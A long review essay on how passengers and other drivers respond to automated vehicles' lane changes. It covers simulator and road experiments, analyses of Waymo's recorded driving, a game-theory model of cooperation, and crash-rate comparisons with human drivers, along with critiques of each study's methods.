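In 40 of MOBIL's 132 lane changes, a vehicle in the target lane was no more than 0.3 seconds behind or about a metre ahead. This happened in one of the learned model's 102 changes. More people objected to MOBIL's changes when another vehicle was that close (a correlation of 0.38), but a short time to collision made no clear difference. Passengers apparently react to how close the other vehicle is, which time to collision does not measure.

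The comparison applies only to this version of MOBIL. With the usual settings, the rule regularly made more than 22 lane changes in 200 seconds and caused several collisions, so van den Haak raised its thresholds. Another tuning might have narrowed or widened the difference.

### How much passengers differ

The standard deviations in the table are about twice the averages because a small group pressed the key very often. It is hard to tell whether these people disliked the driving more or just pressed more readily. Those who pressed often gave only slightly lower ratings than others (a correlation of −0.11). But videos that drew many presses received much lower ratings (a correlation of about −0.83). Key presses are therefore a good measure of which driving people dislike, but a poor measure of how much a particular person dislikes it.

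Some videos showed mist that hid everything more than 40 m away, a distance covered in 1.2 seconds at 120 km/h. Both controllers ignored the weather, and their simulated sensors still had a range of 200 m. In the mist, presses for the learned model rose from 3.2 to 4.3 per video, and its safety rating fell from 4.18 to 3.92. A lane change that is safe based on sensor data can look reckless to a passenger who sees much less, so a car may need to drive more gently in mist.

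Online videos made a large sample affordable, at 25 US cents per person, but 44% of the participants lived in Venezuela and nobody supervised them. Viewers also cannot feel braking or sideways forces, which probably greatly affect comfort.

In *A Driving Simulator Investigation on the Aggressiveness of an Automatic Lane-Change System*, 22 people experienced systems that chose lane changes more or less aggressively. The level of aggressiveness affected how safe they felt the changes were, whether they agreed with them, and how they looked at the vehicle behind in the target lane. This suggests that passengers judge a lane change partly by watching that vehicle, which fits the Delft result.

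People who disagree with an automated vehicle's driving may take over if they can, whereas robotaxi passengers can only complain afterwards. *Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure* (2025), from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), tested 48 people in a simulator with a system that drives itself but lets the person in the driver's seat take control. When they had to leave a blocked lane, 65% switched the system off just before or during the lane change. As a group, people with the system changed lanes faster and steered less steadily than people who drove throughout. The blockage may have prompted them to take over, whatever they thought of the system's timing.

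### Do drivers leave automated cars less room?

Researchers programmed the aggressive drivers in the Georgia simulation to target automated cars. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) studied real drivers on a quiet public road in the Netherlands. Eighteen men drove their own cars near a test car that always had the same professional driver. In some runs, the test car carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the wheel low, where his hands were less visible. The team kept the test car's speeds the same, so differences in the participants' behaviour probably came from their beliefs about the car.

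As the test car approached at 40 km/h, each participant lowered a hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out ahead of it. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to be automated. Partway through, the researchers gave 17 of the men a note that either praised the car's abilities or warned about its limits. After the favourable note, the smallest gap participants would accept fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds on average. When they moved back in after overtaking, they left a gap of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds without a note. The warning had no significant effect, perhaps because participants could see somebody in the driver's seat who could take over.

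The effect of the notes is uncertain, because only eight or nine men received each one. The two groups' acceptable gaps already differed by about 2 seconds before anyone read a note, which is more than the change that followed. The gesture also carried no risk, so drivers who really have to pull out may be more careful.

Participants did not follow the test car more closely when it appeared to be automated. Soni and colleagues suggest this is because the following driver is responsible for keeping the distance. When a driver pulls out or moves back in ahead of the automated car, that car has to keep the distance, and people seem to trust it to do so. If this is right, automated cars will get less room mainly when somebody changes lanes in front of them, which would fit the shorter cut-in gaps that researchers measured ahead of Waymo's cars.

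### Does the car have to be recognisable?

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) had ten people follow an automated car and a human-driven one at up to 60 km/h. When the cars looked alike, people followed both in the same way. When they could tell the cars apart, "believers" followed the automated one more closely, "sceptics" stayed further back and the rest made no change.

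Recognising an automated vehicle may not be enough to change how people drive around it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found that participants overtook in the same way whether or not the oncoming vehicle was automated, although they knew which it was. According to the paper, participants in earlier experiments accepted smaller gaps when researchers had told them how the automated vehicle behaves, but there was no significant difference when researchers had not. The Dutch road test only partly fits this pattern. Its participants accepted smaller gaps even before they read a note, though they had received a briefing on how to recognise the car.

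In a pilot study by TRL, a British transport research organisation, a few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated vehicle, but most said they had decided by the size of the gap and whether it seemed safe. TRL concluded that people had too little experience of automated vehicles to treat them differently.

Drivers may learn to recognise automated cars even without labels. Stange (2020) found that 51 drivers could identify automated vehicles on a motorway by the way they drove, and felt as safe near them as near human drivers. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), 38 people drove behind automated cars in a simulator, with and without a cyan light strip in the rear window. The light made no significant difference to when they overtook, how closely they followed or how they rated the car. The researchers thought participants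 might have recognised the unmarked cars by their strict obedience to traffic rules.

They also asked German driving instructors about learner cars, an older example of recognisably cautious vehicles. In the 40 usable replies, 21 instructors preferred to drive without a sign and 11 preferred to have one. Some instructors said other drivers were more considerate when they saw the sign, but more instructors reported riskier behaviour, such as cutting in too close.

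### Driving next to platoons

Automated vehicles may also affect how people drive around one another. In *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2022), 51 people drove three simulated motorway trips. The first had only human-driven traffic. In the other two, 43% of vehicles were automated and travelled 0.3 seconds apart in platoons of two or three. On one of these trips, the platoons used any lane and looked like ordinary traffic. On the other, they had the left lane to themselves, and participants knew this.

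Participants' following distances and accepted gaps at ramps did not change significantly when platoons drove in every lane. When participants drove next to the dedicated lane, they followed about 7% more closely and accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter at on-ramps. These gaps are the sum of the time gaps ahead and behind, about 4 seconds in ordinary traffic, so the largest reduction was about half a second, or 13 m at 25 m/s. Razmi Rad and colleagues think drivers were imitating the platoons, which is risky because people cannot react as fast as connected vehicles.

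Every participant drove in ordinary traffic first, so practice in the simulator could explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of the on-ramp result, because the two later trips came in random order and only the trip with the dedicated lane produced significantly shorter gaps at ramps. Practice is a more likely explanation for the shorter gaps drivers accepted when moving back to the right after overtaking, which shrank by 9% with platoons in every lane and 11% beside the dedicated lane. Lane changes to overtake, which are closest to the truck scene, showed no clear pattern.

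Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, detected no effect of a dedicated lane on the gaps people kept to the vehicle ahead. But they compared separate groups of 15 to 17 people, and differences between individuals accounted for more than half of the variation in the main results, so they could easily have missed a change of 7%.

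Their 63 participants also drove in traffic with different shares of automated trucks. As the share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers kept the same distance behind each type of vehicle throughout. The proportion fell because they left more room behind trucks and spent more of their following time behind them, up from 8% to 48%. The figures are consistent with drivers following closely about 31% of the time behind cars and 5% behind trucks, whatever the mix. Comparing only the averages would have wrongly suggested that drivers became more cautious.

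### Simulators, small samples and first impressions

Chen and colleagues review how well simulators represent real driving. One study found no significant difference between the following distances people chose in a simulator and on the road. Another found that simulator drivers braked more gently, responded more slowly and were less sensitive to closing speed, all of which affect how a driver reacts when a car moves into the lane ahead. Chen and colleagues used virtual-reality headsets, whose wearers typically perceive distances as about three-quarters of their true length, so the 60 m lag gap in the truck scene might look like 45 m. Simulators are therefore better for comparing two conditions than for setting a minimum gap in metres.

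These errors can spread if engineers use the results elsewhere. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (2025) took the gaps that people accepted at a junction in a driving simulator and built them into SUMO. This is a sensible way to make simulated drivers more realistic if people accept similar gaps on real roads.

Small samples are especially problematic when people react in opposite ways. In the Dutch road test, half of the participants followed the supposedly automated car more closely and half left more room. Believers and sceptics may have cancelled each other out, but chance would produce much the same split. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports significant changes in more than 90% of its participants, but they adapted in different ways, so the overall size of the effect remained unclear. The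 samples are also unrepresentative. Most of the 18 Dutch men worked in science, technology or engineering, and 51 of Chen and colleagues' 63 participants were under 30.

Most participants have also spent only minutes near an automated vehicle. In the Dutch test, participants who had followed the test car before overtaking it moved back in closer with each encounter, perhaps because people become bolder as they learn that the car can handle it. If so, short experiments understate how closely drivers will eventually move in. Passengers' reactions could change too. *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* describes a better design for testing this, in which 28 people rated their discomfort on simulated automated drives twice, a year apart.

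### When a courteous pause looks like hesitation

In the truck scene, if the automated car waits for the faster car to pass, the faster car's driver doesn't have to brake. The automated car's passenger may notice only that it didn't take a usable gap.

In one scene of the experiment with the cyan light, an automated car ahead of the participant signalled to move into the middle lane, where traffic was travelling at 130 km/h. The gaps were too small for its software, so it stayed in the right lane at 110 to 120 km/h with its indicator on. It forced nobody in the middle lane to brake, but only 26% of participants had expected this behaviour. Most wanted it to change lanes, or to cancel the signal and speed up. In a traffic jam, the automated car kept a gap of at least 5 seconds and let other vehicles in. About 76% expected that, though some participants behind it complained that it let in too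 many.

Drivers may not want an automated car to yield to them every time. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three automated cars in a virtual-reality driving simulator: one that always yielded, one that never did and one that responded to what the other driver was doing. People had better experiences with the responsive car. A car that always yields can be hard to deal with because it gives the other driver no sign that it has detected what they are doing.

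Passengers and other drivers probably agree about the worst lane changes, such as the unsafe one in Mattas and colleagues' Nashville tests. They are more likely to disagree about lane changes that are safe but make the new follower slow down a little. Researchers could measure this disagreement by showing the same lane changes to some people from the passenger's seat and to others from the new follower's seat.

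Because passengers differ so much, van den Haak recommends adapting the car's behaviour to each one. This makes sense for smoothness and for the minimum time a lane change must save, since the passenger bears most of the consequences. It is harder to justify for the lag gap, because a passenger who chose a smaller gap would also be choosing it for the driver behind.

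## Recordings of automated vehicles: how they change lanes on real roads

In most experiments with people, the researchers decided how the automated vehicle would behave. Recordings from public roads show what automated vehicles do in ordinary traffic. Most research on their lane changes uses data published by Waymo.

### What Waymo's recordings contain

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset consists of 103,354 clips from six US cities, each 20 seconds long, or about 574 hours in total. Each clip contains one Waymo car, whose sensors track the vehicles around it ten times a second. According to Ali and colleagues, urban streets make up 96.5% of the dataset, so it provides little evidence about motorway lane changes like the one in the truck scene.

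The recordings are useful because they include human drivers on the same streets, which allows direct comparisons like the one in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*.

Waymo released the clips to help engineers build software that predicts movement. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe the drawbacks for other research in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's track using readings from before and after each moment, which can hide abrupt braking or a sideways wobble. Waymo has also added no new driving since the first release in 2021, only maps and sensor data for the same clips.

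### Do automated vehicles leave more room?

Ali and colleagues compared 147 discretionary lane changes by Waymo cars with 151 by human drivers, all from 2019. The average lag gap was 15.2 m for the automated vehicles and 8.8 m for the human drivers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). The average lead gap was smaller for the automated vehicles, at 15.3 m compared with 16.9 m. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the automated vehicles kept larger lead and lag gaps.

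Some of the published figures must also be wrong. The automated vehicles' lead gaps are reported to range from 4.0 to 66.3 m with a standard deviation of 75.6 m, but a standard deviation cannot be larger than the range.

Wen, Huang and colleagues provide a better comparison in *Analysis of discretionary lane-changing behaviors of autonomous vehicles based on real-world data*. They manually reviewed 28,358 clips and found 180 suitable lane changes by Waymo cars and 178 by human drivers. They measured the gaps in seconds of travel as the lane change began. The average lead gap was 1.70 s for automated vehicles and 1.51 s for human drivers, a significant difference. The average lag gaps were almost identical, at 1.58 s and 1.56 s.

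The Waymo cars therefore left more room ahead than a human driver would, but no more room for the new follower. Leaving more room ahead is a reasonable way to avoid hitting the car in front, but it is not evidence of greater courtesy. The smallest lag gap a Waymo car accepted was 0.37 s. The UN rules, which don't apply in the United States, would normally require at least one second, but the 0.37 s gap may have grown before the car reached the lane line.

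### How smoothly do they move?

The largest difference that Ali and colleagues report is in smoothness. During a lane change, the standard deviation of acceleration averaged 0.20 m/s² for automated vehicles and 1.13 m/s² for human drivers. Automated vehicles probably drive more smoothly, but a more than fivefold difference looks too large. Measurement error may explain part of it, because a car can measure its own motion much more precisely than that of a vehicle 40 m away, and small errors in position become large errors in acceleration.

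Wen and colleagues found a much smaller contrast using a different measure. Acceleration at the start of a lane change had a standard deviation of 0.65 m/s² for Waymo cars and 0.81 m/s² for human drivers.

The new follower's speed varied about 19% less behind an automated lane changer than behind a human-driven one, with an average standard deviation of 0.85 m/s instead of 1.05 m/s (p = 0.046). Its acceleration varied about as much in both cases. However, the automated vehicles were in faster traffic, starting their lane changes at 13.3 m/s on average, compared with 11.8 m/s for human drivers. Freer-flowing traffic may explain some of the steadier driving.

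In a shorter paper, *Exploring Discretionary Lane-changing Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles Using the Waymo Open Dataset*, the same team counted how often the new follower's speed changed by more than 20%. This happened in 43% of automated lane changes and 50% of human ones. With about 180 cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The count also includes followers who sped up, so it doesn't measure how many had to brake.

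### Are slow lane changes better for the drivers behind?

The three main studies disagree about how long a lane change takes, although all of them use Waymo's data.

| | Automated lane changes | Human lane changes | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 147 | 151 | 7.6 s automated, 5.9 s human |
| Wen and colleagues | 180 | 178 | 6.4 s automated, 6.6 s human |
| Chung and colleagues | 533 | 7,103 | about 4.2 s for all vehicles together |

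The main reason is probably that the teams defined the start and end of a lane change differently. Ali and colleagues searched each car's sideways path for sudden changes, while the other two teams looked for steady movement from one lane centre towards the next. It is therefore uncertain whether automated vehicles are slower at all. Ali and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the durations. It implies that 29% of automated lane changes finish within half a second, although the shortest in their data took 4.5 seconds.

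If the measured difference is real, it could have both benefits and drawbacks. Ali and colleagues regard longer lane changes as smoother and safer, but warn that a car changing lanes slowly occupies two lanes for longer, which could reduce the road's capacity and frustrate other drivers.

A rough calculation suggests that both effects are small. If its sideways speed rises for the first half of the lane change and falls for the second, a typical car in a 3.5 m lane straddles the line for about a third of the time. That is 2.5 seconds of a 7.6-second lane change and 1.9 seconds of a 5.9-second one, so the slower lane change blocks both lanes for about half a second longer. In a full lane where a car passes every two seconds, the extra time takes up at most a quarter of one car's place.

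The slower car also takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the line instead of 2.0, which gives the new follower slightly more warning. In light traffic, the extra warning probably matters more than the lost half second, because the lane has room to spare. In dense traffic, the delay could matter more, but the recordings contain very little heavy congestion. The car's speed as it enters its new lane probably matters more than either effect, because a slow entry opens a void ahead of the car.

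### From near misses to a crash risk

Crashes are too rare to appear in a few hundred lane changes, so Wen and colleagues estimated the risk from near misses. They used extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from the highest water level in each of the past 30 years. The method has four steps:

1. For each lane change, they found the smallest gap time. This is the time between the lane changer clearing a spot on the road and the new follower reaching it. A gap time of zero or less means a crash.
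2. They kept the gap times below 3 seconds, which left 177 automated and 173 human lane changes.
3. They reversed the sign, so that the most dangerous cases had the highest values, and fitted a curve to them.
4. They extended the curve to zero and took the share of it at or beyond that point as the crash risk.

The curve is

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ε(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ε)}

crash risk = 1 − G(0)

Here μ sets where the curve lies, σ how widely it spreads and ε how quickly its tail falls off. The researchers let μ vary with the distance to the new follower and the difference in speed. A longer distance or a faster lane changer moves the curve away from zero and lowers the risk.

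The estimated risk was 1.0% for an automated lane change (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9%) and 2.0% for a human one (0.3 to 7.8%). Wen and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the intervals overlap so much that the true risks could be equal or the automated one higher.

Both percentages are too high to be the literal chance of a crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles of driverless service. If the cars changed lanes by choice only once every ten miles, a 1% risk per lane change would mean about 57,000 crashes. The curve overestimates the danger partly because it treats a short gap time as a step towards a crash, although attentive drivers may keep short gaps on purpose and react before the gaps close.

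The fitted curves give reason to doubt the ratio between the two risks, which might still be right even if both are far too high. If the new follower is 10 m behind and travelling at the same speed, the published coefficients imply a crash risk of about 8% behind an automated vehicle and 3% behind a human driver. The lower overall figure for automated vehicles therefore doesn't show that they are safer in the same gap.

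The method also leaves out lane changes that drivers or automated vehicles abandoned, which may include some of the most dangerous. It works best when each extreme value is the highest of many independent readings, but a six-second lane change provides only about 60, each nearly the same as the one before.

### Sorting drivers into cooperative and defective

Chung and colleagues used a much larger sample to study how the lane changer and the new follower treat each other. In 533 of the 7,636 lane changes they studied, a Waymo car moved in ahead of a human driver. In 1,706, a human driver moved in ahead of a Waymo car, and the other 5,397 involved only human drivers. No Waymo car changed lanes ahead of another one.

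The researchers described each lane changer by ten measurements, such as duration, sideways acceleration and gain in speed, and each new follower by four. They used k-means clustering to divide the lane changers into two groups, and did the same for the followers. This method starts with two centre points, assigns each vehicle to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. The method doesn't label the groups, so the researchers looked at the averages and called one group cooperative and the other defective, the usual game theory term for uncooperative behaviour.

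| Group average | Cooperative | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer: duration | 4.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Lane changer: strongest sideways acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Lane changer: change in speed | −0.2 m/s | +1.4 m/s |
| New follower: hardest braking | 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| New follower: change in speed | −5.0 m/s | +1.5 m/s |

By this measure, 69.0% of automated lane changers were cooperative, compared with 57.9% of human lane changers. Among new followers, 33.1% of Waymo cars and 26.1% of human drivers were cooperative.

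For lane changers, the "cooperative" label describes how gently they move. None of the ten measurements covers the lag gap or what happened to the driver behind. A car that drifted slowly into a much too small gap would therefore probably count as cooperative, and a driver who changed lanes quickly into a large gap could count as defective despite inconveniencing nobody.

The label is even more doubtful for new followers, because those who braked are counted as cooperative. A driver may brake to make room or because another driver has forced a way in, and Hidas also had difficulty telling these apart in his video from Sydney. The follower may also have been slowing for a red light. This is often hard to check, because 71.7% of the traffic-signal states in Waymo's data are missing or unknown, according to Zhang and colleagues.

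The published counts also put human followers in the braking group in 32% of automated lane changes and 25% of human ones, a less favourable result for automated vehicles. People may be more willing to make room for a Waymo car, or Waymo cars may more often make people brake. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but differences in traffic could explain some of it. The result also fits poorly with Wen and colleagues' finding of steadier followers.

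### Payoff tables and social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, both sides do better if both cooperate, but at least one has a reason not to. To look for these dilemmas, Chung and colleagues estimated a payoff table for each lane change. The table gives each driver a score for each of the four combinations of cooperating and defecting.

Nobody can observe these scores directly, so the researchers inferred them from behaviour. They took 11 measurements from just before each lane change, including speeds, accelerations and gaps, and searched for the scores that best explained which group each driver ended up in. The model assumes that

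chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(C − D)))

where C and D are the scores the driver can expect from cooperating and defecting. If λ is zero, the driver chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably the driver picks the better option. The estimated λ was higher for Waymo cars than for human drivers when the other driver was human, so their choices were more predictable.

Most of the dilemmas were of two kinds. The scores below are invented to show the difference from the new follower's point of view.

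| What the two drivers do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Follower makes room, lane changer moves gently | 2 | 3 |
| Follower holds speed, lane changer moves gently | 3 | 2 |
| Follower makes room, lane changer pushes in | −1 | −1 |
| Follower holds speed, lane changer pushes in | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the follower does better by holding speed whatever the lane changer does. If the lane changer reasons the same way, both get 0 when they could have had 2. In the Stag Hunt, the follower is happy to make room for a considerate driver and refuses only for fear that the driver is pushy. A clear signal and a slow approach to the line could solve a Stag Hunt by removing that fear, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the follower would still do better by holding speed.

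Overall, lane changers faced a dilemma in 4% of lane changes and new followers in 11%. Human followers faced one in 93 of the 533 lane changes by automated vehicles (17%), but in only 497 of the 5,397 that involved two human drivers (9%). Of the 93 dilemmas behind automated vehicles, 70 were Prisoner's Dilemmas. If the scores are right, people more often have a selfish reason not to make room for an automated vehicle than for another human driver.

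The scores may be wrong, though. In the one example that Chung and colleagues publish in full, the follower's highest score comes from braking for a lane changer who pushes in, which a driver is unlikely to want. The score is probably high because followers often have to brake in this situation and the model treats that braking as a preference.

The model also predicts behaviour only moderately well. Its accuracy in predicting which of the four combinations occurs, calculated from the published test results, is about 53%, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common one. The 4% and 11% figures are therefore best read as a demonstration of the method.

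They also simulated how behaviour might change over time by placing 400 vehicles on a grid, where each repeatedly played the lane-changing game with its neighbours and sometimes copied a neighbour of the same type that was scoring better. Cooperation increased whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the vehicles were automated. However, real drivers rarely learn how a stranger's approach worked out, and an automated vehicle's behaviour changes mainly when its maker updates the software. In this study, a cooperative follower is also one that brakes, so more cooperation would not necessarily make traffic smoother.

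### Was the lane change discretionary?

A car travelling at 13 m/s covers 260 m in a 20-second clip. If it changes lanes halfway through, the clip shows only the next 130 m, so a driver who moves left to overtake looks the same as one who moves left for a turn 300 m ahead.

Ali and colleagues tried to remove mandatory lane changes by excluding those within 80 m of an intersection and those into turning lanes. They acknowledge that they would need more than 20 seconds of driving to be certain a lane change was not mandatory. Wen and colleagues judged each case by eye, also from no more than 20 seconds of driving. Chung and colleagues removed lane changes within intersections and those linked to a turn, but otherwise did not separate mandatory from discretionary lane changes. In their cooperative group, lane changers lost a little speed on average, which suggests that many changed lanes for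 some reason other than to go faster.

Mistakes of this kind could make automated vehicles look more patient than they are. A robotaxi follows a planned route and may move into the correct lane long before a turn, when it has time to wait for a good gap. If human drivers make such lane changes later, more of theirs will fall within 80 m of the intersection and be excluded from the comparison. The automated group would then contain more unhurried mandatory changes than the human group.

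### What newer recordings add

Waymo has changed its software a great deal since 2019, so the three studies may not describe its current cars. As an independent check, Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless Waymo cars from a helicopter in the Phoenix area in January 2023. They recorded 13 lane changes with both a new leader and a new follower, and compared them with 200 from Waymo's data.

For each pair of lane changes, the researchers lined up the two recordings as closely as possible in time, then measured how much the positions, gaps and relative speeds still differed. They also corrected for errors in the aerial measurements. The 13 newer lane changes differed from the older ones more than the older ones differed from one another (p = 0.0086).

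That p-value probably overstates the evidence. The test shuffled 2,600 comparisons as if they were independent, but all of them involve the same 13 lane changes. One or two unusual lane changes could therefore affect hundreds of comparisons. The measure also has no direction, so it cannot show whether the newer lane changes were bolder or gentler.

Other parts of the study suggest that the newer cars hesitate less. When a queue moved off at a green light, these Waymo cars followed the vehicle ahead after about 2 seconds, faster than in any of the 169 cases in the older data. But there were only seven newer cases, and the older data may exaggerate delays for everyone. Human drivers second in the queue took 2.9 seconds on average in Waymo's clips, but 2.3 seconds in a separate traffic-camera study.

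Wen and colleagues argued that the clips are reasonably representative because other research also found Waymo's cars to be cautious. But the main study they cite also used Waymo's data, so it is not an independent check. The helicopter recordings are independent, and they are a good reason not to assume that results from 2019 apply to the present fleet.

Recordings from outside the car could solve several of these problems. Cameras like those above Interstate 24 in Tennessee can follow vehicles for several kilometres, so they could show whether an automated vehicle took an exit soon after changing lanes, and what happened to drivers too far back for its sensors to detect.

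## Crash statistics: whether cautious vehicles crash less

Wen and colleagues had to estimate risk from near misses, but Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for researchers to count actual crashes. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so researchers can count their crashes but can't calculate a crash rate.

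### Which crashes count

Companies have to report much smaller collisions than human drivers do. Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated vehicles to report any crash that damages property, and NHTSA's national rule of 2021 initially covered any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

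For *Rise of the machines*, the study behind that announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of them (22%). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough to compare with human drivers' police-reported crashes. That is 1.3 per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.1 for human drivers. Counting all 372 of the Waymo crashes in the study would raise the rate to 7.4 and make the automated cars look nearly twice as likely to crash as human drivers.

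Some earlier studies may have had this problem. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) cites one that found a higher crash rate per mile for automated vehicles than for conventional ones.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so a drop in reports after that date does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. The change especially affects reports of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, only 11% of which Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting to the police.

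Another mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Waymo gives the US figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The human baseline of about 2.1 in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts crashes, so comparing a fleet's rate with it would make the fleet look worse than it is.

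### Which roads to compare

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with all human driving on non-freeway roads in each urban area. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two methods give almost the same human injury-crash rate once both include that allowance. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while the figure from Teoh and colleagues is about 1.3, or 1.9 with the allowance. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the streets its cars used, because they drove mainly in the city itself, while the area Teoh and colleagues used includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's own injury-crash rate there at 0.3, which is lower than either human figure,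 though the gap is larger with Waymo's benchmark.

### The newest rates

The newest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers covers 56.7 million miles, and the company applies the same method to its longer record. The table covers crashes in which anyone was injured, regardless of fault. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Injury crashes, 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference (95% interval) |
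|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% (−79 to −85%) |
| At intersections, between vehicles | 15 | 404 | −96% (−94 to −98%) |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 12 | 68 | −82% (−69 to −91%) |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | −48% (−36 to −58%) |

For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Teoh and colleagues used fewer miles but separated rear-end crashes in which the Waymo vehicle struck another vehicle from those in which it was struck. A ratio below 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

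| Police-reportable crashes, 50 million miles | Waymo crashes | Ratio to the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.45) |
| Rear-end, Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Rear-end, another vehicle hit Waymo | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Injury counts favour robotaxis somewhat, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty. That can't explain most of the difference, though, since crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

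It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from caution. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so an automated vehicle would probably crash less than that average even if it drove as boldly as a sober, attentive person. To isolate caution, researchers would need to compare versions of the same software that accept gaps of different sizes. Waymo pools data from its software releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. In the figures from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the fall could be chance because there were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second.

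### Sideswipes and lane changes

The low rates of lateral crashes and sideswipes are encouraging, but they don't directly measure how safely automated vehicles change lanes. They include crashes in which another driver drifted into the automated car. They are also calculated per mile, so a car that rarely changes lanes would have fewer of these crashes even if each of its lane changes were as risky as a human driver's.

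In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This requires no mileage data, so the comparison can include every US operator. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Most of these crashes therefore did not happen while an automated vehicle was moving into another lane. Some of the stationary vehicles may have stopped in an awkward place, perhaps partway through a lane change, but the percentages don't show how many.

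Jang also found that sideswipes can look unusually common or unusually rare among automated vehicles' crashes, depending on which crashes count as serious. If a crash counts when either vehicle is towed, sideswipes make up 2.2 times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers'. If it counts only when the other vehicle is towed, the ratio drops to 0.34. The second definition is probably fairer, because fleet companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a scrape that a human driver would ignore.

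### No separate rate for freeways

None of these rates covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison. There appears to be no separate freeway crash rate for driverless cars, so the statistics provide almost no direct evidence about lane changes like the one in the truck scene.

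On city streets, the human benchmark for lateral injury crashes is about one per 4 million miles. If the human rate on freeways were the same, a fleet would need to drive about 15 million freeway miles without such a crash to show that its rate was lower. A fleet that had these crashes half as often as human drivers would need about 64 million miles to show this.

### Do cautious cars get hit from behind?

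The claim that cautious vehicles crash less comes mostly from California's crash reports. Favarò and colleagues analysed those from September 2014 to March 2017. According to Jang's summary of their results, most of the crashes were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, usually when it was stopped or nearly so. In *A Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Lane Change*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2020) cite a figure of 57% for such crashes to support their argument that conservative driving leaves automated vehicles vulnerable to aggressive drivers.

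A high share of rear-end crashes does not by itself show that a car is rear-ended more often. If the car stops causing crashes but other drivers keep hitting it from behind, that share rises. In Waymo's newest figures, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the human benchmark, but Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile than the benchmark.

That 48% includes crashes in which the Waymo car hit someone else, so it doesn't answer the question either. Teoh and colleagues separate the two kinds of crash. By their figures, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind at a rate 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's cars are therefore unlikely to be hit from behind much more often than human-driven cars, at least in crashes serious enough to report.

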